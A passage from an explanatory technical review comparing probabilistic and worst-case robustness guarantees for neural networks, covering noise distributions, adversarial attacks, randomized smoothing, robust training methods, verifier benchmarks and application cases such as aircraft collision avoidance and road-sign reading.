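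Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not implemented the method yet. In its basic form, every combination of input intervals becomes a new interval for each neuron in the next layer. With five inputs and ten intervals each, each neuron in the first hidden layer of an aircraft network would have 100,000 intervals. That layer has 50 neurons, so there would be $10^{250}$ combinations to pass to the next layer. They say an implementation may need to merge intervals, which would loosen the bounds.

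### From one distribution to all of them

Using a larger family of distributions makes the result depend less on assumptions but brings it closer to the worst case. If the family includes every distribution on the input set, the highest violation probability is 1 when any input violates the property and 0 otherwise, so bounding it amounts to worst-case verification.

A guarantee over even a narrow family of distributions can be nearly as strict as the worst-case property. For example, the family of all distributions within a total-variation distance of 0.01 of $D$ includes distributions that move 1% of the probability to any chosen input. If the network has a violating input, the highest violation probability in the family is therefore the probability under $D$ plus 0.01, however rare violations are under $D$. So a limit of one in a million can hold across the family only if the worst-case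 property holds.

For image classifiers, the family can contain distributions over the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the highest violation probability over a family of noise distributions is at least the probability under any one of them, and at most the share of images that some allowed change can make the network misclassify. The highest probability equals this upper bound if the family includes every distribution and the noise may depend on the image. If all images must share one distribution, the worst case is a single change applied to every image, which may cause fewer misclassifications. For example, if two images are each misclassified under only one change, and that change is different for each image, no single change makes the network misclassify both.

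### Searching for the worst noise

Researchers rarely know the real noise distribution. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the robustness of 229 trained image classifiers to random noise under a stated "input model", the assumed distribution of the noise. Wang and colleagues argue that usual choices such as uniform or Gaussian noise are only illustrations, and that assessors often cannot feasibly justify a distribution for each application. They search for the noise distribution that makes a classifier fail most often.

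The program models the noise as a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. A small network sets the mixture's weights, centres and spreads, which can depend on the image, its label, both or neither. The program draws a low-resolution noise pattern, enlarges it to the size of the image and squeezes its values into the allowed range. It adjusts the mixture over 50 passes through the training images to lower the correct label's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other label. It then draws noise for the test images that the classifier labels correctly and counts how often the noise changes the label.

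The table shows results for four classifiers on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 grey levels per pixel. The last column gives the share of images for which a standard set of attacks found a change that fools the classifier.

| Classifier | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Worst noise found | Some harmful change exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 23.7% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 13.2% | 100% |
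| VGG16 | 6.6% | 10.9% | 25.5% | 100% |
| WideResNet50 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 18.7% | 99.99% |

The choice of distribution changes which classifier looks best. ResNet18 has the lowest violation probability under uniform noise, but ResNet50 and WideResNet50 both have lower ones under the worst noise found. Across these classifiers and eight others trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two harder image datasets, the violation probability is 2.6 to 10.5 times higher under the worst noise found than under uniform noise.

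These figures show that assuming uniform noise can be much too optimistic, but they don't show how high the violation probability could get. Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but it is only a lower bound on the worst violation probability in the family, because the search may miss worse distributions. They prove that the search settles near a point where small adjustments no longer help, which may be far from the worst distribution.

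The experiments suggest that it often is. On ResNet18, with seven Gaussians, noise that depended only on the label changed the classifier's answer in 35.1% of cases, while noise that could depend on both the image and the label did so in only 23.7%. The more flexible version could ignore the image and produce the same noise, so a perfect search would have found at least 35.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative estimates, but noise that depended on the image alone changed the answer least often, in 15.8% of cases. The table uses noise that could depend on both, so its figure for ResNet18 is at least 11 percentage points too low, and the others may be too low.

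It is also unclear which family of distributions the search should cover. A very narrow Gaussian centred on a harmful change is nearly equivalent to that change, so with enough detail in the noise patterns and no limit on how narrow a Gaussian can be, the worst violation probability for all four classifiers would be close to 100%. The lower figures depend on the low resolution of the patterns, the number of Gaussians and the quality of the search, none of which is based on measurements of real noise. For example, using twelve Gaussians instead of seven raised the figure for ResNet18 from 23.7% to 26.9%.

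Wang and colleagues intend the family to represent, for example, all the noise that a set of sensors could produce. To define such a family, an assessor would have to measure how strongly the errors of neighbouring pixels depend on each other, how much the errors vary between cameras, and how far they can concentrate on a single pattern. The assessor would then assume limits on a family of distributions instead of assuming a single distribution, and testers could check those limits against new data from the cameras.

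## Does a small violation probability protect against an attacker?

A violation probability measures how often randomly drawn inputs violate a property. An attacker searches for violating inputs, and their rarity does little to slow a good search. An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the correct label's lead over the other labels. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces this lead, moves the image back into the allowed norm ball if it has left it, and repeats. In the earlier comparison of noise distributions, uniform noise changed ResNet18's answer in only 2.8% of cases, although attacks found a change that fooled it for every image.

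A small violation probability limits an attacker who can only try random noise, but most attackers can do better. If one input in a million is a violation, 1,000 random tries have a 0.1% chance of finding one, and a million tries have a 63% chance.

### How close a rare violation can be

Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number. Suppose that a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the image separates the correct label from a wrong one. The noise crosses the boundary only if its component in that one direction exceeds $r$. This component has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many pixels the image has, so the violation probability is

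$$p = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. A violation probability of one in a million gives $r = 4.75\,\sigma$. The typical length of the whole noise vector is $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528} = 388\,\sigma$. The boundary is therefore only 1.2% as far away as the noise usually reaches, but the noise almost always goes in other directions.

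With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise changes a typical pixel value by about 64 of the 255 grey levels. If all the pixel values affect the boundary equally, the attacker can cross it by changing each one by 0.78 grey levels, or 78% of them by one level, which a person would not notice.

Making violations rarer moves the boundary only a little further away. At a violation probability of one in a billion, the boundary is 6.0σ away, 26% further than at one in a million, but certifying the lower probability by random testing takes a thousand times as many samples. Even at a probability of $10^{-100}$, the distance to the boundary is only 5.5% of the typical noise length.

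An attacker who knows the weights can find the direction to the boundary with one gradient calculation. An attacker who sees only the scores can change each input value in turn and see how the scores change. If the boundary is flat, finding the direction this way takes 150,529 queries, while random noise takes a million tries on average to produce one violation.

The problem is much smaller for networks with few inputs. With 784 pixels, a flat boundary that noise crosses with probability one in a million is only 17% of the typical noise length away from the input. With five inputs, as in the aircraft networks, the boundary is about twice the typical noise length away, so an attacker has to make a change larger than typical noise to cross it.

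### Density and distance

Real boundaries are not flat, and the violation probability alone does not determine the distance to the nearest violation. For example, the violating inputs could form a cone that starts right beside the image and covers a millionth of all directions. The violation probability would again be one in a million, but an attacker would barely have to change the image. The violating inputs could also be all those more than 391σ from the image. Their probability would be about the same, but the nearest one would be further away than typical noise reaches.

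The second shape protects the original image but not its noisy copies. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a noisy copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being a violation, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 4.75σ of a violation, whatever the shape of the violating region. An attacker who starts from a typical noisy copy therefore needs only a small directed change to reach a violation.

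Baluta and colleagues illustrate the conflict between density and distance with the two classifiers described earlier. As a numerical example, suppose that within a disc of radius 1 around the input, the first classifier mislabels everything more than 0.6 from the input, while the second mislabels only a thin spike that starts 0.3 from the input and covers 5% of the disc. Noise drawn uniformly from the disc fools the first classifier 64% of the time and the second 5% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.5 can always fool the second classifier but never the first.

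Researchers measure the density of violations partly because it is easier than finding the distance to the nearest one. That distance is hard to calculate for large networks, and attacks only give an upper limit on it, which may fall when someone invents a better attack. A bound on density is more reliable because it does not depend on the attack, but a user who expects attackers needs to know the distance.

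Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit situations with an effective adversary, where the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They add that their splitting method may miss counterexamples less likely than its floor. One of their experiments used a floor of $e^{-250}$, which in the flat-boundary example corresponds to a boundary at 22σ, or 5.7% of the typical noise length. Splitting could therefore report a violation probability of zero for an image that a small directed change would push across the boundary.

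### Does low density go with resistance to attacks?

Baluta and colleagues tested whether the two measures agree in practice. For each image, they used their sampling verifier PROVERO to find the largest norm ball with an adversarial density of about 0.1% or less, and called its radius the adversarial hardness. They then ran two attacks that use the network's internals. They repeated PGD at 30 perturbation sizes to find the smallest that worked, and ran the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, measured by Euclidean distance.

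For each of 38 networks, Baluta and colleagues calculated the correlation between adversarial hardness and the attack's distance over 25 images. The average was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. The correlations for individual networks ranged from 0.39 to 0.99. For the five large ImageNet networks, the averages were lower, at 0.72 for PGD and 0.65 for C&W. They report that every correlation is significant at the 1% level, but a correlation of 0.39 over 25 images is not.

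These results show that, within the same network, images with a low density of violations tend to be harder to attack. This could help a tester find a network's most vulnerable images without access to its weights. The correlation does not show that attack distances are large, because it does not depend on scale. With a flat boundary, the radius at which the density reaches 0.1% is proportional to the distance to the boundary, so the correlation across images is exactly 1, even though the radius is about 126 times the distance for a 224 × 224 colour image.

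Baluta and colleagues also suggest using adversarial hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. Correlations within each network between hardness and the perturbation size at which attacks succeed do not support this, because the ratio between the two can differ between networks. Suppose one network has a typical hardness of 0.20 and attacks succeed at 0.02, while another has a typical hardness of 0.15 and attacks succeed only at 0.05. Even if the correlation were perfect across each network's images, comparing hardness would favor the first network, which is easier to attack. Baluta and colleagues do caution that hardness is not the same as the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

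### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a probability under noise into a worst-case guarantee by changing the classifier. Earlier work had proved weaker guarantees for the same idea, including the PixelDP defence that Baluta and colleagues tested. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. From any classifier $f$, they build a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

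$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. If $f$ answers "cat" for all but one in a million noisy copies, $R$ is at least $4.75\,\sigma$, the same distance as in the flat-boundary example.

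The proof asks how much an attacker can gain by shifting the image by $\delta$, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The wrong answers had a probability of one in a million in the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that their probability in the new cloud is highest if they fill everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even in that case, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(-4.75 + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

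which is 0.3% after a shift of 2σ, 4% after 3σ and 50% after 4.75σ. Up to that point "cat" keeps its majority. The argument assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for networks of any size.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to the original network $f$. $f$ may mislabel an image right next to the input while $g$ still answers correctly, because such mistakes are a small minority among the noisy copies. A company that certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ gets no protection from the certificate. Using $g$ also takes more computation, since each answer requires running $f$ on many noisy copies.

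Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the radius comes from random testing and holds with a stated confidence. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "cat", the zero-failure rule at 99.9% confidence bounds the probability of a wrong answer at 0.0069%, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A million copies would raise this only to 4.35σ. Adding more noise increases the radius faster, but $f$ then has to classify noisier images.

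The table shows the trade-off on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee up to the given radius. The last column shows how much each number in the image changes when a change of that length is spread evenly over all 150,528 of them.

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Grey levels per number |
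|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. The radii are small, though. Researchers often let attackers change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels, and such a change can have a Euclidean length of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table.

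*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers. It also notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only Euclidean balls, and that researchers have been working on other shapes. According to *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), randomized smoothing was still the state-of-the-art method for certifying images against perturbations of bounded Euclidean norm.

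### Training against most perturbations

If making violations rarer also moved them further from the input, networks trained to withstand random noise would also resist attacks, which training experiments can test. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, on unchanged images. Adversarial training attacks each image and trains on the result, which improves resistance to attacks but reduces accuracy on unchanged images.

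*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise that ignores the worst share $\rho$ of the perturbations around each image. Suppose 0.5% of the perturbations around an image cause a loss of 8 and the rest cause a loss of at most 0.2. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss, here 8. With $\rho = 1\%$, the new objective for this image is at most 0.2, so training can ignore the rare failures and focus on other images.

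Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare events cause most of the difficulty of worst-case training, and that adversarial training overcompensates for them. They prove that, in certain high-dimensional settings, a classifier that withstands most perturbations can be as accurate on unchanged images as the best possible classifier, but one that withstands all perturbations cannot. They also show that learning to withstand most perturbations takes no more training data than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness can require an arbitrarily large amount. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, their method beat all others by six percentage points at withstanding 99% of the perturbations in a norm ball.

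None of this guarantees protection against attackers, because an attacker will look for the perturbations that the objective does not penalize. In the flat-boundary example, a tolerance of 1% allows a boundary 2.33σ from the input, which is 0.6% of the typical noise length.

### Adversarial training against noise training

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods in PRBench. The table gives their results for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The noise level is the largest change to any pixel value, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. "Uniform noise" means training on randomly perturbed images. "CVaR" is Robey and colleagues' method, named after conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share of randomly sampled perturbations. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training. AT-PR runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the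 largest region of other adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the noise scores only on images that a network labels correctly without noise, but they calculate accuracy under attack on all test images. The last two columns multiply the noise scores by the accuracy on unchanged images, so that both measures cover all test images.

| Training | Unchanged images | C&W attack | Noise 0.03, correct images only | Noise 0.1, correct images only | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.1, all images |
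|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 47.1% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

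Training on uniform noise made violations much rarer but gave no protection against the attack. Under noise of 0.1, the share of correct answers that survived rose from 61.7% to 82.3%, but accuracy under attack stayed at zero. CVaR training reached 33.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, but C&W reduced it to zero, so the PGD attack had missed existing violations. Zhang and colleagues report near-zero accuracy under strong attacks for both methods across all the datasets and network designs they tested.

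Adversarial training, however, made random violations rarer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it provides robustness to noise without additional training for it, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target noise.

The results on all images do not support this conclusion when the noise is small. Under noise of 0.03, the network with PGD training labels 83.5% of all images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the network with ordinary training. Its near-perfect noise score counts only the images it gets right without noise. Adversarial training does better at 0.1, but that is more than three times the noise level the networks were trained for. Training on Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise narrows this advantage. Under uniform noise of 0.12, the Gaussian-trained and PGD-trained networks both label about 79.5% of all images correctly,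 and at 0.08 the Gaussian-trained network leads by 89.8% to 82.1%. KL-PGD is still ahead at 0.12, with 82.9%.

The same choice, whether to count images that the network mislabels without noise, explains part of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that Robey and colleagues' code includes these images, and removed them because being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness. Among the remaining images, 98.0% withstand at least 99% of perturbations with PGD training and 92.6% with CVaR. Counting all images gives 82.2% and 83.2%, so CVaR is slightly ahead. Robey and colleagues' definition requires the true label, so a robustly wrong image already counts as a failure. But when all images are counted, ordinary training reaches 85.2% and training with uniform noise 89.4%, so CVaR is not the best method on either measure.

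Adversarial training also generalises less well. With PGD training, accuracy under attack was 25 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. Each pass through the training data took 30 seconds with PGD, compared with 3 for uniform noise, 61 for CVaR and 160 for AT-PR. For a network that faces only small random noise, training on uniform noise is faster and leaves more images correctly classified, but none of the noise-based methods in the table protects against an attacker.

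### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

A more recent method tries to improve on adversarial training under random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) starts from a bound on the violation probability. A violation means that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, so the network gives the correct label a probability of at most ½ and the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, at most about 10% of the noisy images can be violations. The published bound is written in terms of two probability distributions but reduces to this argument.

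The obvious way to improve this bound is noise training, which minimises the average loss under random noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir instead generate adversarial examples. They start from a random image and take 100 steps that each add a little noise and then move towards the original image and a higher loss. In theory, weighting these examples by $e^{-0.42 \times \text{loss}}$ turns the average back into an average over random noise. In practice, this would give the difficult images almost no weight, so they use 0.001 instead of 0.42. An image whose loss is 10 higher than another's then gets only 1% less weight, which makes the method close to adversarial training with an unusual attack.

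They tested two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the table gives results for one design on one dataset. The PGD attack may change each number in the image by up to 8 grey levels, or 0.03. The noise levels are much higher. The noise scores again appear to count only images that the network labels correctly without noise, since they exceed the accuracy on unchanged images. MART is another variant of adversarial training.

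| Dataset and network | Training | Unchanged images | PGD attack | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| | Adversarial (MART) | 78.6% | 51.3% | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| | Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Ordinary | 70.4% | 0.0% | 25.5% | 6.2% |
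| | Adversarial (PGD) | 49.6% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| | Adversarial (MART) | 42.6% | 24.7% | 92.0% | 66.5% |
| | Probabilistic adversarial | 50.0% | 17.3% | 92.3% | 67.1% |

The new method had the highest noise score for all four combinations at all four noise levels. Its lead over the best competitor was at most 0.3 percentage points at a noise level of 0.1, and between 0.3 and 3.5 points at 0.2. Under the PGD attack, it scored 5 to 15 points lower than ordinary PGD training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir say this agrees with their theory, because the weights stop the network from concentrating on extreme cases.

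The tiny weights make that explanation doubtful. Removing them lowered the CIFAR-100 score in the last column from 67.1% to 64.0%, a surprisingly large drop for differences of about 1%. The same scaling factor, applied to adversarial training with a simple one-step attack, raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.6% on one combination and had almost no effect on the other three. The published scores have no error margins, and chance differences between training runs could explain these results, as well as a lead of less than one point.

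The loss under attack is larger and appears in all four combinations. It may come from how the method generates its examples, since the method penalises Euclidean distance but does not limit the change in each number to 8 grey levels. The competing methods trained within that limit, so the PGD attack matched their training, while the noise tests used levels at least three times as high as any they had trained on. Repeating the comparison with the same perturbation limits for all methods, and several training runs for each, would show how much of the gain and the loss comes from the method itself.

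## When does a probabilistic property match what people want better than a worst-case one?

A driver may not care about noise that makes a network fail once in a million tries, but probably cares about a pattern that makes it fail and that an attacker can find in seconds. Mangal and colleagues and Webb and colleagues independently argued that most applications are like the first case. They rely on three premises: inputs usually arise by chance rather than malice, most applications can tolerate some failures, and useful networks either violate worst-case properties or are too large for anyone to prove that they satisfy them.

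### Inputs that arise by chance

Mangal and colleagues consider local robustness too strong a requirement for a network that nobody is attacking, because some inputs in the norm ball are much less likely than others and a failure at a very unlikely one may be acceptable. Using a probability under the real input distribution addresses both this complaint and their objection to hand-picked inputs mentioned earlier. In a companion position paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso suggest that one could reasonably call a network robust if it is not robust only at very unlikely inputs.

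But even without an attacker, inputs do not always arrive at random. Suppose an engineer uses a network to predict the strength of bridge parts, and the network badly overestimates one design in 10,000. For a randomly chosen design, the risk is small. But if a program scores a million designs and picks the one with the highest predicted strength, about 100 of the candidates have inflated scores, and the winner is probably one of them because picking the highest score favors overestimates. Similarly, if a chatbot answers 1% of the phrasings of a request harmfully, an ordinary user who tries ten phrasings has a 9.6% chance of getting a harmful answer.

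A network that controls a machine affects its own inputs, because each action changes the next sensor readings. If testers record sensor readings while a person drives a robot, they will collect few from right beside a wall, because the person keeps away from walls. A network that steers less well will end up beside walls more often. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that even a few violating inputs can have a major impact on an agent's safety.

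Testers can record inputs while the network itself is in control and calculate the probability under that distribution. This works as long as the network and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining can make the robot steer differently and visit different places, so testers have to record again. For the bridge parts, the relevant distribution is over the designs that the search selects, so the engineer has to run many searches and check each selected design by other means.

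The companion paper also argues for probabilistic properties on the grounds that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. That conclusion does not follow from the randomness, because training produces a particular network, which a verifier can then check. In the 2026 verification contest, one tool proved 1,982 worst-case properties, most of them about trained networks. The argument is more convincing for strict global robustness, which no useful classifier satisfies, but as explained earlier, the reason is the boundary between labels and not the training.

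### Where the failures fall

Webb and colleagues argue that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the violation probability is below a threshold. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They think a perfectly robust network is almost certainly unachievable, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell.

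Someone who accepts a failure rate may still object to where the failures fall. Suppose a network that recognises spoken emergency calls fails on one call in 10,000. It might fail equally often for everyone, or it might fail on 10% of the calls from one speaker in 1,000 and never for anyone else. The average is the same, but in the second case a few speakers face a failure rate 1,000 times the average. A property can rule this out by limiting the violation probability within each group $G_j$:

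$$P_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \notin Q \,\big|\, x \in G_j\big) \le \theta \quad \text{for every } j .$$

Setting a separate limit for each group takes more testing than setting one overall limit. A single limit of one in 1,000 requires 4,605 samples without a violation at 99% confidence. Applying that limit to each of 50 groups requires about 8,500 such samples per group, or 426,000 in total, to establish all the limits together at the same confidence. Testers also have to name the groups in advance, and a group that nobody thought of can still have a high failure rate. Smaller groups bring the property closer to a worst-case one. If every input is its own group, any limit below 1 forbids all violations.

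*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects to the probabilistic approach more generally. It argues that a finite number of samples cannot verify a limit on the share of violating perturbations around an input, so practical guarantees end up nesting three probabilities. For example, a certificate might state with 99% confidence that, for at least 95% of images, at most 1% of the noise changes the label. The objection about verification is too strong, because samples can support such a claim if testers allow a margin around the limit, as PROVERO does. The objection about nested probabilities is fair, because each percentage needs its own justification and a customer who remembers only "99%" won't know what it refers to.

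### Can useful networks satisfy worst-case properties?

When Webb and colleagues made their case, exact verifiers could not handle common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues ran them on 3,373 queries in the main track. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 (94%), finding counterexamples to 1,182 and proving the other 1,982. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

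The 94% is weaker evidence about networks in general, because participants vote on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and many of the queries are easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then bound propagation, decided 46% of all queries. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounts for only 18 queries, so the total doesn't show whether α,β-CROWN solved any of them. Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

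A benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen gives clearer evidence for image classifiers. He trained six networks with methods designed to make robustness provable, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table shows the three networks of standard width. "Change" is the largest allowed change to any pixel value, in grey levels out of 255.

| Images | Change | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
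|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Across all six networks, the verifier left only 5% of the queries undecided, so the claim that nobody can prove robustness is false for networks like these. The claim that useful networks are not robust has much more support. For changes of up to 8 grey levels, the network can be both correct and robust on at most 37% of the images, even counting every undecided image as robust. It also mislabels 43% of unchanged images, compared with about 5% for the ordinary ResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The two networks have different designs, so training may not explain the whole gap, but there is a trade-off within single designs too. When Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two networks with increasing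 weight on robustness, accuracy under attack rose and accuracy on unchanged images fell in both.

These networks were trained to be easy to verify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that solving challenging properties with a reasonable amount of computation often remains infeasible. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers would ideally like to understand robustness in all relevant balls of inputs, and are typically not interested in a single one. Mangal and colleagues considered global robustness both too strong and computationally intractable. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to a version of global robustness with two tolerances.

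### The choice of ball

A proof of robustness is useful only if its input set is relevant to the application. Researchers often choose this set by convention. For example, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) limits the largest change to any pixel, "following other research". One contest benchmark instead considers a robot's camera moving indoors, but only by about 0.01 millimetres and turning by about 0.00025 degrees, which its proposers call tiny. A robot's owner would learn almost nothing from such a proof about what happens when the camera shakes by a centimetre.

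Switching to a violation probability doesn't solve this problem if the researcher keeps the same ball and samples uniformly from it, because both the ball and the distribution are still arbitrary. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, says that the radius should come from the system's specifications and the perturbations from its operating conditions. The probabilistic form does let an engineer photograph the same object many times and use the measured variation directly, without choosing a ball.

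### Two random images are almost never close

Written out, Mangal and colleagues' definition of probabilistic robustness, which draws pairs of inputs, is

$$P_{x, x' \sim D}\big(\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le k\,\|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon .$$

The outputs here are the network's scores, which may change gradually from one label to the next. A useful classifier can therefore satisfy this property, although its label may change when two scores are nearly equal. The choice of $k$ matters because every ReLU network satisfies the property with $\epsilon = 0$ if $k$ is large enough.

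The condition that the two inputs are close causes more trouble. Uniformly random images almost never meet it, as calculated earlier, and real images would rarely meet it either, even though they are much more alike. Suppose, generously, that real images differ in only ten independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and that two images are close if no feature differs by more than 8/255. The chance for one feature is 6.2%, so the chance for all ten is about 8 in $10^{13}$. A collection of a million images contains about 500 billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of them would be close. Real photographs surely differ in more than ten ways, which would make close pairs even rarer.

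Any close pairs that do occur are therefore likely to be duplicates. Suppose one image in 100,000 is the same black frame from a covered lens. Two independent draws are both black frames with probability $10^{-10}$, over 100 times the probability of drawing any other close pair. About 99.2% of close pairs would then consist of two black frames. The network gives both frames the same output, so these pairs always satisfy the property, and with $\epsilon = 1\%$ every network would pass, however it treats other images.

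Mangal and colleagues' algorithm finds regions that may contain violating pairs, samples pairs from each region and discards those that are not close. It then adds up the estimates for all regions and compares the total with $\epsilon$. The published description has no step that estimates how often two draws from $D$ are close, which is the denominator of the conditional probability. An implementation would need this estimate, which would be hard to obtain for images.

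The definition works better when a network has few inputs. For two aircraft encounters with five uniformly distributed inputs each, the chance that every input differs by at most a tenth of its range is about one in 4,000, so testers could collect plenty of close pairs. For images, testers can draw one image from $D$ and generate the other from it, for instance by taking a second photograph. Zhao describes a measure of this kind, total statistical robustness, which is the probability that both images get the same answer. Because it averages over images, it still needs separate limits for separate groups.

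### An advisory that an aircraft must never give

A worst-case property fits well when an aircraft's collision-avoidance network must never report "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and flying straight towards it. The requirement itself defines the set of inputs, so nobody has to choose a ball around a sample input, and such encounters are dangerous however rarely they occur.

A violation probability per input would also be misleading because consecutive inputs are similar. An aircraft that enters a violating region may stay there for several seconds and get the same wrong advice at each reading. The failures then come in runs, so the next reading may not correct the mistake even if the average failure rate is low.

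The worst-case property is practical to check here because the network has only five inputs. In early work on the aircraft networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. The 2026 contest allowed about two minutes for each of its 186 queries on these networks. If the network violates the property, a low violation rate doesn't make it acceptable.

The proof doesn't cover sensor errors in the other aircraft's position. Those errors are random, so the sensors need a probabilistic requirement even if the network doesn't.

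### Camera noise on a road sign

A probabilistic property suits electronic noise in a car's camera better than a worst-case one. The noise comes from physical processes that don't depend on the network, so it practically never changes every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. A norm ball around a photograph of a stop sign includes such patterns, and requiring robustness against them would reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Engineers can measure the real noise by photographing signs repeatedly at different light levels, which gives them the distribution that a probabilistic property needs.

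A car sees the same road sign many times, so a probabilistic property for sign reading should have two levels: it should limit the fraction of signs on which the network misreads many frames. Suppose a sign is in view for three seconds, the camera takes 30 frames per second, and the car takes a majority vote over the 90 frames. Consider two networks that each misread 1% of all frames. If the first misreads 1% of the frames of every sign, independently, the vote fails for fewer than one in $10^{60}$ signs. If the second misreads every frame of 1% of the signs, the vote fails for one sign in 100.

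The engineer could therefore allow 10% of noisy frames to fail for each sign, but allow no more than one sign in 100,000 to exceed that limit. Even if each frame has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority vote fails less than once in $10^{20}$ signs, as long as the errors are independent. Dirt on the lens or a low sun affects all 90 frames in the same way, so the engineer should treat these as separate situations and not as noise.

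### Equal treatment in lending

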